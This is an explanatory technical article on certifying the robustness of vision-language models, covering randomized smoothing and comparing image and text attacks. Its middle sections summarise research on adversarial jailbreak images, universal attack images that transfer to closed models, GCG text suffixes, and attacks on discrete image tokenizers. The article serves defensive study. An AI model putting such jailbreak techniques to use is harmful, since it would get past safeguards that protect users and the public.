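# Certified robustness for language models that take images, audio and other continuous inputs

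## What a robustness certificate says and how an image reaches a language model

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a model's input, within a stated limit, can alter the model's decision. Researchers first developed such proofs for image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into fixed classes, after they found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels could change a classifier's answer. Many language models now accept images as well as text, and some accept sound, so the same weakness now affects them. A vision-language model is a language model that takes an image together with text and answers in text. Most research on attacks also involves images or video. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 works on attacks and vulnerabilities, of which 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio.

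### From pixels to vectors

A colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. An 8-bit file stores each number as an integer from 0 to 255. Software usually divides by 255, so that the values run from 0 to 1. LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023, works on images of 336 × 336 pixels, which makes 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 separate numbers. (The model is old by now, but its design is simple and researchers still use it as a test bed, for instance to compare image encoders in *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026).)

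Uploaded pictures rarely have the right size, so software resizes them before the model processes them. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 1,075 × 1,520 pixels. The software shrinks the page to 924 × 1,307 pixels, then pads the height to 1,316, a multiple of 28, because Claude processes images in blocks of 28 × 28 pixels. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, and its "high" detail setting shrinks a picture of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels to 1,600 × 1,600. A proof about the resized image covers only changes to that image, so a guarantee about the uploaded file must also account for the resizing. The resized image can still be very large. Anthropic's *Vision* guide sets a limit of 4,784 blocks per image for recent Claude models, or roughly 11 million pixel values.

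The next component, the image encoder, is a network that turns pixels into vectors (fixed-length lists of numbers) for the language model to read. LLaVA-1.5 uses the encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder divides the image into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. Vo (2026) explains in *From Pixels to Prompts* that this kind of encoder flattens each patch into a list, maps the list to a vector, and then passes all the vectors through layers of self-attention, in which each vector draws information from the others. A change in one corner of the picture can therefore affect every vector the encoder outputs.

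A projection then converts those vectors to the length of the language model's word vectors. In the configuration that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, the encoder produces 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and the projection converts each one to 5,120 numbers. The first LLaVA, from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix multiplication for this. Its successor, from *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a small neural network instead, which has two layers according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). Training in the LLaVA recipe adjusts the projection and later the language model, but leaves the encoder's weights unchanged.

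The main change in newer models is that they compress the image into fewer vectors. Gemma 3, an open model family from Google, splits an 896 × 896 pixel image into 4,096 patches, then averages over neighbouring patches to produce 256 vectors (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The document reader in *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) instead joins each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one, so a 448 × 448 image becomes 196 vectors, which enter the language model as ordinary inputs.

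A text prompt takes a much shorter route. Software splits the characters into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically with tens of thousands of entries or more. Each token has a number that identifies its row in a table of vectors, so converting text to vectors takes only a lookup, with no encoder. In the LLaVA design, the language model receives the image vectors and text vectors, all of the same length, as one sequence. (Other designs keep the two apart and add attention layers through which the language model processes the image vectors.) The language model uses the sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete.

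Text reaches the model as discrete tokens, while an image is a continuous channel, meaning an input made of many finely graded numbers. Tokens number 5,017 and 5,018 may have nothing to do with each other, and no prompt can contain a token halfway between them. Strictly speaking, a pixel is discrete too, since it takes only 256 values. But the steps are small (1/255, or about 0.4% of the range), so values of 128 and 129 look the same to almost anybody. The values also come in a meaningful order, and the network's arithmetic works just as well on values in between. A sound recording, with its thousands of samples per second, is also a continuous channel.

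Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, write the set of possible images as {0, 1/255, …, 1}^d, where d is the number of pixel values. These images form a fine grid of points inside a solid cube. Most proofs cover every point in some solid region of the cube, so they cover every 8-bit image in that region, along with many points that no image file could hold.

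### How to measure a change

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that an attacker has chosen in order to change the model's decision. If x is the list of pixel values and δ the list of changes, the model receives x + δ. The budget, usually written ε, is the limit on the size of δ, and "size" needs a definition. Three are common:

- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length: square all the changes, add them up, take the square root.
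- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, ignoring sign.
- ℓ0 is the number of entries that change at all, by however much. (Mathematicians object that ℓ0 isn't really a norm, and everyone calls it one anyway.)

Suppose an attacker changes a toy image with four pixel values, raising the first by 3 brightness steps, lowering the second by 4 and leaving the other two alone. The ℓ2 size of this change is √(9 + 16) = 5 steps, or about 0.020 on the scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ size is 4 steps, or about 0.016, and the ℓ0 size is 2.

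On a full image the three measures can disagree about which of two changes is the larger. The table compares two changes to a 336 × 336 image:

| Change | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value goes from 0 to 255 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every value moves by one step | 2.28 | 0.004 | 338,688 |

Nobody would notice the second change, but its ℓ2 size is more than twice that of the first. So a guarantee against all changes up to ℓ2 size 1 does not cover a shift of every value by a single step. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn about this mismatch: an attacker who works in a different norm from the defender may find changes that the certificate does not cover. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an ℓ2 size of 1 is enough to change one value by 255 steps, ten values by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand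 by 8.

### Failed attacks and certificates

The obvious way to test a model's robustness is to attack it. A successful attack proves that the model can be fooled, but a failed one is only weak evidence that it can't, because an attack tries so few of the possible images. Within an ℓ∞ budget of one step, each value in a LLaVA-sized image can go down, stay the same or go up, which gives about 3^338,688 different images, a number with more than 160,000 digits. An attack tries a few hundred or a few thousand promising ones, and a better search may succeed where it failed. Many early defences resisted the attacks their inventors had tried but failed against later ones.

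A certificate covers all of those images at once, including the ones that nobody has thought of trying. Writing F(x) for the decision at input x, the claim is

$$F(x+\delta) = F(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon .$$

The certified radius at x is the largest budget ε for which the method can prove this, so it depends on the method as well as the model. It can't exceed the distance from x to the nearest input with a different decision, but it may be much smaller. A successful attack gives an upper bound on that distance, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK*, a survey of certification methods. If an attack succeeds with a change of size 1.2 and the certified radius is 0.5, the true distance is between 0.5 and 1.2.

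A certified radius applies to a single input. To describe a model's performance on a whole test set, researchers report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least some stated value. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The same classifier got 67% of the unmodified test images right. The 18-point difference comes from images that it classified correctly but that could not be certified at that radius. Some of those images may have been vulnerable and others safe, but these figures don't show how many.

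### Soundness and confidence

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, defines a certifier as sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust, and as vacuous if it never certifies anything. A program that answers "not certified" for every input is therefore both sound and vacuous. A complete method certifies every robust input. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, observe that a plain attack search is complete if "no attack found" is read as "robust", although it is not sound.

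Most methods that run on large networks are sound but incomplete, so they can fail to certify a robust input. Suppose a model's score for "harmless" exceeds its score for "harmful" by 3, and no change within the budget can push this lead below 0.5. The decision is then robust, but finding the exact worst-case lead is an NP-complete problem even for simple networks, so the certifier computes a lower bound that takes less computation. Bound propagation, for example, carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer, and each layer makes the range somewhat wider than it needs to be. A lower bound of 0.2 would certify the decision, but a lower bound of −7 would not, even though the decision is robust. For one of the tighter methods of this family, Li and colleagues report certified radii between 1.5 and 5 times smaller than those of complete methods.

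Certificates can also be deterministic or probabilistic. Bound propagation gives a deterministic certificate, which involves no chance. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, and its certificate is probabilistic because the certifier estimates the vote from a sample, and that estimate can be wrong. Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies of each image and limited the chance of a false certificate to at most 0.1% for each image.

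The 0.1% is the chance, at most, that the certifier's own random draws lead to a wrong certificate, not the attacker's chance of success. When the draws are representative enough, which happens at least 99.9% of the time, the certificate covers every change within the budget, so an attacker gains nothing by trying more of them.

### The decision, the changes and the system

Every certificate specifies the decision it protects, the changes it covers and the system it applies to. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a certificate that protects the decision whether a vision-language model's answer counts as harmful or harmless. It covers changes to the image up to a certain ℓ2 size, with the text prompt unchanged. It applies to the vision-language model together with the noise, the vote and a second model that sorts the answers into the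 two classes.

The wording of the answer can vary freely while the decision stays "harmless". The certificate also doesn't imply that the decision was right. A certificate gives a distance within which the decision does not change, so an image that an attacker has already altered can be certified with the wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues make this point most forcefully, using the extreme case of a classifier that gives every input the same class with probability 0.75. Every input gets a certificate, but the classifier is useless. They conclude that certificates risk becoming "security theater", which seems too strong for a defender who knows that the original image was clean, but about right for one who doesn't.

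A certificate often covers a narrower range of changes than a reader would guess. A person would hardly notice a small rotation, but it changes most pixel values by a lot and so falls outside any ordinary ℓ2 budget. A certificate can cover a different family of changes, but then the guarantee applies only to that family. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) certifies predictions under changes of meaning specified by a text prompt, and warns in its impact statement against taking the results as guarantees under arbitrary real-world transformations.

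The certificate of Seferis and colleagues covers the vision-language model combined with the noise and the vote, so an operator who runs the model on its own has no certificate. Rounding creates a subtler mismatch between the system that is certified and the one that runs. Most proofs treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, whereas computers round after nearly every operation. Voráček and Hein built a one-line classifier for which the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around a point, even though the decision was different at a distance of about 0.8. They also supplied a corrected procedure, which adds almost no running time for images.

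Murray ran a comparable test on a formally verified certifier for small image classifiers. On three normally trained networks, his search found no 8-bit image that violated a certificate at the usual budget. He then altered the weights of one of them, which classifies handwritten digits, so that rounding errors grew about a million times larger while its outputs in exact arithmetic stayed practically the same. The altered network classified 98.33% of the test digits correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those certified images, Murray found an image within the budget that the network, when run, classified differently.

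## Why an image gives an attacker more room than text

An attacker who can send a picture along with text has three advantages. A picture has far more adjustable numbers than a short text. An attacker with a copy of the model can also calculate how to change all of those numbers at once, but has to search for effective tokens by trial and error. And developers have done most of their safety training on text, so a model may refuse a written request but comply when part of the request arrives as an image.

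### Counting the bits

An attacker who can choose among 2^n different inputs has n bits of choice. At 8 bits per pixel value, a 336 × 336 colour image holds about 2.7 million bits. If the attacker may move each value by at most 8 steps in either direction (a budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞), each value has up to 17 settings, or log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09 bits, which gives up to about 1.4 million bits for the whole image. A common kind of text attack adds a suffix of about 20 tokens to the prompt. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each token carries 16 bits, so the suffix carries about 320 bits.

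| What the attacker controls | Settings for each number or token | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, no limit | 256 | 2.7 million |
| Whole image, at most 8 steps per value | 17 | 1.4 million |
| Whole image, at most 1 step per value | 3 | 0.54 million |
| 20-token suffix | 65,536 | 320 |

Even the one-step limit gives an image attacker over 1,600 times as many bits as the suffix. This comparison slightly understates the room text gives, because a text attacker can use more than 20 tokens. Matching the image's bits under the 8-step limit would take about 86,500 tokens, the length of a short novel, and some models accept prompts that long. Text attackers keep to short suffixes largely because they have no efficient way to search over long ones.

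### Fort's experiments on activations

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, put numbers on the idea that sheer size makes a model vulnerable. He worked with language models that take only text, but he bypassed the tokens. He directly changed the vectors that the model looks up for the first few tokens of a prompt. (Researchers call a network's internal vectors activations.) He then measured how many output tokens, picked at random beforehand, the changed vectors could force the model to produce exactly. The results followed a simple law:

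$$t_{\max} = \kappa f \frac{a}{n}$$

Here t_max is the target text length at which the attack succeeds half of the time, and a is the number of tokens whose vectors the attacker controls. The attacker may change only a fraction f of the numbers in each vector, and the same change must work on n different prompts, each with its own target. The constant κ varies from model to model.

For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, κ was about 128, so an attacker with full control of a single vector could dictate about 128 tokens. Under the law, an attacker who controls only half of that vector's numbers can dictate about 64. If one change to the full vector has to work on four prompts at once, the limit is about 32 tokens for each.

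Fort also expressed the result in bits. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, a vector has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. The model's κ is 24.2, and it takes 15.6 bits to pick one token from the vocabulary. So the attacker needs 8,192 / (24.2 × 15.6) ≈ 21.7 bits of input to control each bit of output. Fort's summary gives a range of 16 to 25. That range describes the Pythia family, whose largest model has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. For Phi-1, a Microsoft model, the figure was 49.

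For comparison, Fort attacked Pythia-70M by replacing tokens. He had to replace about 8 tokens to force one output token, whereas the activation attack needed only about 1/24 of one token's activations, roughly 200 times less. Per bit, however, the token attack was more efficient, needing 8.3 input bits for each output bit, compared with 21.7 for the activation attack. Fort considers these figures close, given how different the attacks are, and takes this as support for his hypothesis that models are vulnerable when the attacker's input space is much larger than the output space. The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on one very small model.

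### From activations back to pixels

Fort considered models that accept images a practical concern because image vectors enter the language model without ever being tokens. But he did not attack any images or limit the size of his changes.

An attacker who sends a picture controls only its pixels, which the encoder then turns into vectors. In the LLaVA-style configuration from the previous section, the language model receives 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, that is 47 million bits, while the image holds only 2.7 million. So even if every possible image produced different vectors, images could reach only a tiny fraction of the patterns that Fort's attacker could set. The projection also computes each 5,120-number vector from only 1,024 numbers, so most of the entries can't vary independently.

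The encoder offers little protection, because an attacker needs only one pattern that works. Jain and colleagues note that developers often reuse encoders from earlier models trained on a single kind of input, and that these encoders keep their known weaknesses. Pixel changes that fooled older image classifiers can also fool the encoder, which then passes misleading vectors to the language model.

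The bigger problem with the argument from size is that a count of possible inputs doesn't show that any harmful one lies within the budget. The ImageNet classifier that Cohen and colleagues certified in 2019 is a counterexample. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker move any 16,256 of an image's 150,528 pixel values by one step. Specifying which values move, and in which direction, takes about 90,000 bits, some 280 times as many as a 20-token suffix. Yet for 49% of the test images, the certificate shows that none of those changes, nor many others, can alter the classification.

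### Following the gradient

How much all these bits help an attacker depends on how the attacker searches for an input that works. For a network that takes pixels, the attacker can compute a gradient, which is a list of how much a small increase in each pixel value would raise the probability of the answer the attacker wants. A single backward pass through the network computes the whole list. The attacker then changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises this probability, and repeats.

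An attacker can't change a token slightly, so they have to replace it with another and test the result. Gradients can help shortlist the candidates. Fort's token search tried all 50,304 vocabulary entries at each position, or about 400,000 trials for eight positions. His attacks on activations took 300 gradient steps.

In 2023 the difference between the two channels looked enormous. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, ran two leading text attacks against Vicuna, a chat model with safety training. Each attack could change up to 30 tokens, and the goal was to make Vicuna produce a toxic phrase. Success rates ranged from 0% to 8%. When they attacked LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4 through the image instead, they succeeded every time. (They counted any answer that contained the target word. In one case Vicuna swore at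 the user and then explained that it was joking.)

To find out whether Vicuna was robust to text attacks or the attacks were just bad at searching, Carlini and colleagues built test cases for an older model, GPT-2, in which brute force had already found a text that worked. The better of the two attacks solved 11% of these cases, and 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens, so the attacks were missing solutions that existed. The researchers conjectured that a better text attack would succeed against models with safety training, and a method called GCG did so later that year.

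The 2023 comparison therefore largely reflects the search methods of the time. It also changed several things at once, since the image attacks had more bits as well as gradients. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) made a fairer comparison, using the same harmful requests and the same model, Meta's Chameleon. It tested jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. GCG, with a 20-token suffix, succeeded on 64% of the requests. An image attack that adjusted the equivalent of 1,024 tokens succeeded on 71%, with less than 40% as much computation. However, the 71% was measured on a modified version of Chameleon, and the image attack did worse on the unmodified model, as described below.

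### Safety training on text

In *Jailbreak in Pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) argue that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful text but leaves a gap where text and images combine. They attacked two open models, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2. Both would answer harmful requests when the text was innocuous and the harmful part was in the image.

The figures from Carlini and colleagues partly fit this explanation. Vicuna resisted nearly all the text attacks, but image attacks succeeded every time on LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which both use Vicuna as their language model. The image attacks also had a better search method, though, so we can't tell from these results how much of the difference is due to training. Even the effect of safety training on text attacks is unclear. When the attack tokens came after the question, the better text attack succeeded 61% of the time on LLaMA,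 which had no safety training, and 8% on Vicuna, but the rates were 2% and 6% when the tokens came before the question.

There is also evidence that training on text can protect against image attacks. Rando and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers, a defence that changes how a model represents harmful content internally, on a model called Chameleon. They trained the defence only on text attacks, but it cut the success rate of one image attack from 71% to 0% and of another from 70% to 4%. However, the defended model often produced gibberish. Chameleon also handles text and images as one stream of tokens, which may have helped the defence carry over.

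Developers could narrow this gap by including more images in safety training, but that would not change the number of pixels an attacker can alter or how useful gradients are to the attacker.

### Do attack images work on other models?

Later attackers have tried to build universal images, each of which makes a model comply with many different requests. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, built such images for four open models. A second model, called a judge, then classified the answers as harmful or harmless. They also built images using three of the models at a time and tested them on the fourth. The table gives the share of harmful answers for the stronger version of their attack.

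| Model | No attack image | Image built on this model | Image built on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 2.9% | 65.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3.4% | 72.9% | 2.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.5% | 87.3% | 32.2% |

The middle column shows that an attacker with a copy of the model usually succeeds. The last column matters more for commercial models, because their developers keep the weights private. An attacker has to build the image on an open model and hope it also works on the closed one, an effect called transfer. In the results that Rahmatullaev and colleagues present as evidence of transfer, only LLaVA shows a clear rise, and it had the weakest safety training.

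This fits earlier failures. Rando and colleagues tried their Chameleon images on a LLaVA model and raised its rate of harmful answers from 8.8% to 10%, while text suffixes from GCG raised it to as much as 41%. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. Imagine two networks that compute exactly the same function, except that the internal vectors of one are a randomly rotated version of the other's. A change to the input does the same damage to both networks. A change to the first network's internal vectors, applied unchanged to the second, points in a random direction there. It is as likely to help as to harm, and its typical effect shrinks to a fraction

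$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

of the original, where H is the number of entries in a vector. For H = 4,096, that is about 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image in a vision-language model behaves more like a change to internal vectors than like an ordinary input, because the projection gives each model its own way of representing images. This is their answer to the objection that pixels are also an input, and that pixel attacks on ordinary image classifiers do transfer. They compared several open models and found no pair whose image vectors were similar just after the projection. When they attacked the vectors there directly, skipping the encoder and projection, the attacks did transfer. I/O equivalence alone would not have predicted this, so the explanation rests on the measurements, and the rotation argument only illustrates it. The measurements apply only to models that join a ready-made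 encoder to a language model.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, have since achieved more transfer than anyone before them in this group. They built one image on a single open model, Qwen2-VL-7B. On one standard set of harmful requests, it raised the average success rate across five other open models from 6% to 52%. The gains on closed models were smaller:

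| Closed model | No attack | With attack image and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 28% | 42% |
| Claude-3-haiku | 6% | 16% |
| Average | 20% | 32% |

All three are small or old models by the standards of late 2026, and Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests. They also found that transfer tends to weaken as the target model gets larger. The image also comes with a specially worded prompt, which has some effect on its own. Across four of the open models, the prompt succeeded about 25% of the time without an image and 58% with it, and the 25% was mostly because LLaVA complied with nearly everything. Some of the 12-point rise on closed models may therefore be due to the wording.

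Attack images can transfer to some closed models, but these results don't show that they transfer to the strongest ones. The successful image has coarse shapes that resemble letters. Cui and colleagues suggest that different models respond to these shapes because they have all learned to read text in pictures. If that is right, the attacks that transfer best make little use of the fine adjustments that are possible with pixels but not with tokens.

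### Turning images into discrete codes

Some models also convert images into tokens. An encoder computes a set of vectors from the image, and a tokenizer replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list called a codebook. Chameleon represents an image as 1,024 codes with at most 16,384 possible values each, so the language model receives about 14,000 bits instead of millions. The replacement step also breaks the gradient, because a tiny change to a vector usually leaves the nearest entry the same and occasionally switches it to another. In theory, these two effects remove much of the attacker's advantage.

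Converting images to discrete tokens helps much less against attacks in practice than one would hope. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked UniTok, a recent tokenizer, using an approximate gradient in place of the one that discretization removes. UniTok's average accuracy on three image classification tests fell from 84.1% to 0.0% when each pixel value could move by just 2 steps. The accuracy of a language model that uses UniTok to answer questions about pictures fell from 66.9% to 10.0%.

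Another tokenizer, TiTok, encodes an image as only 128 codes, which would be about 2,000 bits even at 16 bits per code. Models built on TiTok still dropped from 77.3% to 4.0% on classification and retrieval tasks under the same budget. Even attacks that didn't change the final answer changed 125 or 126 of the 128 codes on average. Rounding to the nearest entry can't remove a small pixel change if the encoder has already magnified it.

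Bhagwatkar and colleagues then retrained only the tokenizers' encoders, using attacked images. With one of the retrained encoders, UniTok scored 65.1% under the 2-step attack, but its score on unmodified images fell from 84.1% to 77.8%. Retraining changed how strongly the encoder reacted to small changes in its input, but not the codebook or the number of bits going in and coming out. I think this is the best evidence against inferring vulnerability directly from a bit count.

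Discrete codes did hinder the attack on Chameleon. Rando and colleagues got their 71% success rate by replacing the codebook step with a smooth approximation, both when they built the images and when they tested them. When they passed the same images through the real tokenizer, the success rate was 47.5%, lower than the 64% for GCG's text suffixes. A second version of the attack, which produced the 72.5% reported in their abstract, scored 70% in the same test with its approximation and 0% without it. Among these attacks, text therefore worked better than images against Chameleon as released. Later results on UniTok suggest that this was a limit of the attack method more than a lasting property of discrete codes.

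### What the extra room means for certificates

A certificate is more valuable when the attack space is larger, because failed attacks cover a smaller share of what an attacker could try. Gradient attacks on images are strong, so their failure is better evidence of robustness than the failure of a weak token search. But UniTok's 65.1% accuracy after retraining isn't certified, so a better attack could still lower it.

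How useful that is depends on who the attacker is. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a malicious user, who wants the model to misbehave, from a malicious third party, who plants something in material that an honest user passes to the model. A malicious user can send any image. Many of the jailbreak images above began as random pixels, with loose limits or no limits on the changes, so a certificate for the small neighbourhood of an ordinary photograph does not cover them. A third party who tampers with a photograph usually needs it to still look normal, and a small budget fits that case much better.

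Whether a useful certificate exists depends on how quickly the model's decision can change as the pixels change, and on whether anyone can prove a limit on that rate. Continuous inputs also help the defender. Randomized smoothing relies on the fact that a defender can add a little random noise to every pixel and still have a recognisable picture.

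## Randomized smoothing of the image input

Randomized smoothing replaces a model's answer on an image with a majority vote over its answers on many noisy copies of that image. Researchers call the original model the base model and the full voting system the smoothed model. A tiny change to an image can flip the base model's answer, but it barely changes how likely each noisy copy is, so it can shift the vote only a little. A short formula gives the largest possible shift.

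### From votes to a radius

The noise is Gaussian, which means that every pixel value gets its own random number from a bell curve centred on zero. The standard deviation σ sets the strength. On the scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 is heavy noise that moves a pixel value by about 100 brightness steps on average. Cohen and colleagues certify an image classifier's decision in four steps:

1. Run the base model on 100 noisy copies and note the most common class, A.
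2. Run it on a new, much larger batch of n noisy copies, often 10,000 or 100,000, and count the k copies that it assigns to A.
3. From k and n, compute a lower bound on p_A, the probability that the base model answers A on a noisy copy.
4. If the bound is above one half, return A and the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), with the bound in place of p_A. Otherwise abstain, which means returning no certificate.

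Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z. Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, with Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) ≈ 3.09. Because Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, a bare majority gives a radius near zero.

The certifier draws two batches because the winner of the first vote may have won partly by luck. Estimating p_A from the same votes would therefore tend to give too high a value.

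A class can win with less than half of the votes if the other classes split the rest. The full theorem covers this case by including the runner-up's probability p_B, which gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Cohen and colleagues noticed that most of the remaining votes usually go to a single runner-up, so they set p_B = 1 − p_A, which gives the formula in step 4.

Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, a statistical method from 1934. The observed share k/n might overstate p_A by chance. So the certifier picks a failure probability α, usually 0.001, and finds the value p at which k or more votes for A would turn up with probability exactly α:

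$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{\,i} (1-p)^{n-i} = \alpha .$$

If the true p_A were below this p, a count of k or more would be even less likely. When all n copies agree, only the last term of the sum remains, so the equation becomes pⁿ = α and the bound is α^(1/n).

If σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and the base model answers "cat" on all of 100 noisy copies, the bound is 0.001^(1/100) ≈ 0.933, Φ⁻¹(0.933) ≈ 1.50, and the certified radius is 0.75. If the model answers "cat" on all of 10,000 copies, the bound rises to about 0.9993 and the radius to 1.60. The table also includes the case where the model answers "cat" on only 90% of the copies.

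| Noisy copies | Radius if all agree | Radius if 90% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 0.63 |

In the right-hand column the radius can never exceed 0.64, its value when p_A is exactly 0.9, and 10,000 copies already come close to that limit. In the middle column it keeps growing, though by less with each tenfold increase in copies. Extra copies are therefore useful mainly when the vote is nearly unanimous.

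### Deriving the formula

Suppose an attacker changes the image x to x + δ. Noisy copies of x follow a Gaussian distribution centred on x, and noisy copies of x + δ follow a Gaussian with the same covariance centred on x + δ. The base model answers A with probability p_A on noisy copies of x, and the certificate needs a lower bound on the probability that it answers A on noisy copies of x + δ. Because p_A is the only thing measured about the base model, the bound has to hold for every classifier that answers A with probability p_A on noisy copies of x. The bound is therefore set by whichever of these classifiers answers A least often on noisy copies of x + δ.

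For any noisy image z, compare how likely it is in the two clouds:

$$\frac{\text{density of } z \text{ around } x+\delta}{\text{density of } z \text{ around } x} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The worst classifier labels enough noisy images A to make up a probability of p_A in the first cloud, but as little probability as possible in the second. To build it, the designer labels images A in order of the ratio above, starting with the lowest, and stops when their total probability in the first cloud reaches p_A. The ratio depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. The images labelled A therefore form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

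The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, proves that no other classifier with the same p_A answers A less often in the second cloud. Any such classifier must leave out part of the half-space and instead assign A to a region outside it that is equally probable in the first cloud. Points outside the half-space have a higher ratio of probability density in the second cloud to density in the first, so this swap makes the classifier answer A more often in the second cloud.

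What remains is arithmetic. Along the direction of δ, the noise is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ. To hold a probability of p_A in the first cloud, the half-space must end at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) beyond x. The second cloud sits ‖δ‖ closer to that boundary (‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of the change), so the worst classifier answers A there with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

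The guaranteed vote share for A stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, A keeps at least 61% of the vote after a change of size 0.5, and the guarantee holds only for changes smaller than about 0.64.

Improving the formula for R requires more information about the base model. Cohen and colleagues proved that for every change δ larger than R, some base classifier has the same vote at x but a different smoothed decision at x + δ. For a half-space classifier, R is the exact distance to the boundary.

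For other classifiers, R can be far smaller than the true robust radius. For example, a base model that takes a single number as input might answer B between −0.66 and 0.66 and A everywhere else. At 0, with σ = 1, A gets 51% of the vote and a certified radius of 0.025. But moving the input in either direction raises A's share, so no change to the input could alter the smoothed decision.

### Why the architecture doesn't matter

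The proof uses only one fact about the base model, p_A, so it works for a network of any size or design, even one whose answers are partly random, as a language model's often are. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) traces this to the heavy overlap between the noise clouds of nearby inputs. The base model receives only a noisy copy, which contains little evidence about which of two nearby inputs it came from, so no network's answer probabilities can differ much between them. If σ = 0.5 and two images are 0.5 apart, the best possible guesser identifies the right image from a single copy 69% of the time. At a distance of 0.1 the figure is 54%, close to chance.

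The noise is also far larger than the changes it protects against. On a 224 × 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 norm of about 194, roughly 100 times the largest radius in the table above. The noise can be this large because it is spread over 150,528 directions, and only its component along the attacker's direction matters. That component has a standard deviation of 0.5, about the same size as the attack.

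Randomized smoothing suits continuous inputs such as images. If Gaussian noise is added to an image, a small change in the pixel values shifts the noise distribution only slightly, so it still overlaps almost completely with the original. The overlap shrinks smoothly as the change grows, at a rate that can be calculated. Tokens are discrete and can't be shifted by small amounts, so certificates for text need a different kind of noise.

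### Choosing the noise level

For a given vote, doubling σ doubles the radius. But more noise hides more of the picture, so the base model makes more mistakes and the vote becomes less one-sided. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet classifier at each of three noise levels and certified it using 100,000 noisy copies of each image. The table shows the largest radius a unanimous vote could give, the accuracy on unchanged images, and the certified accuracy at four radii.

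| σ | Largest radius | Unchanged | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

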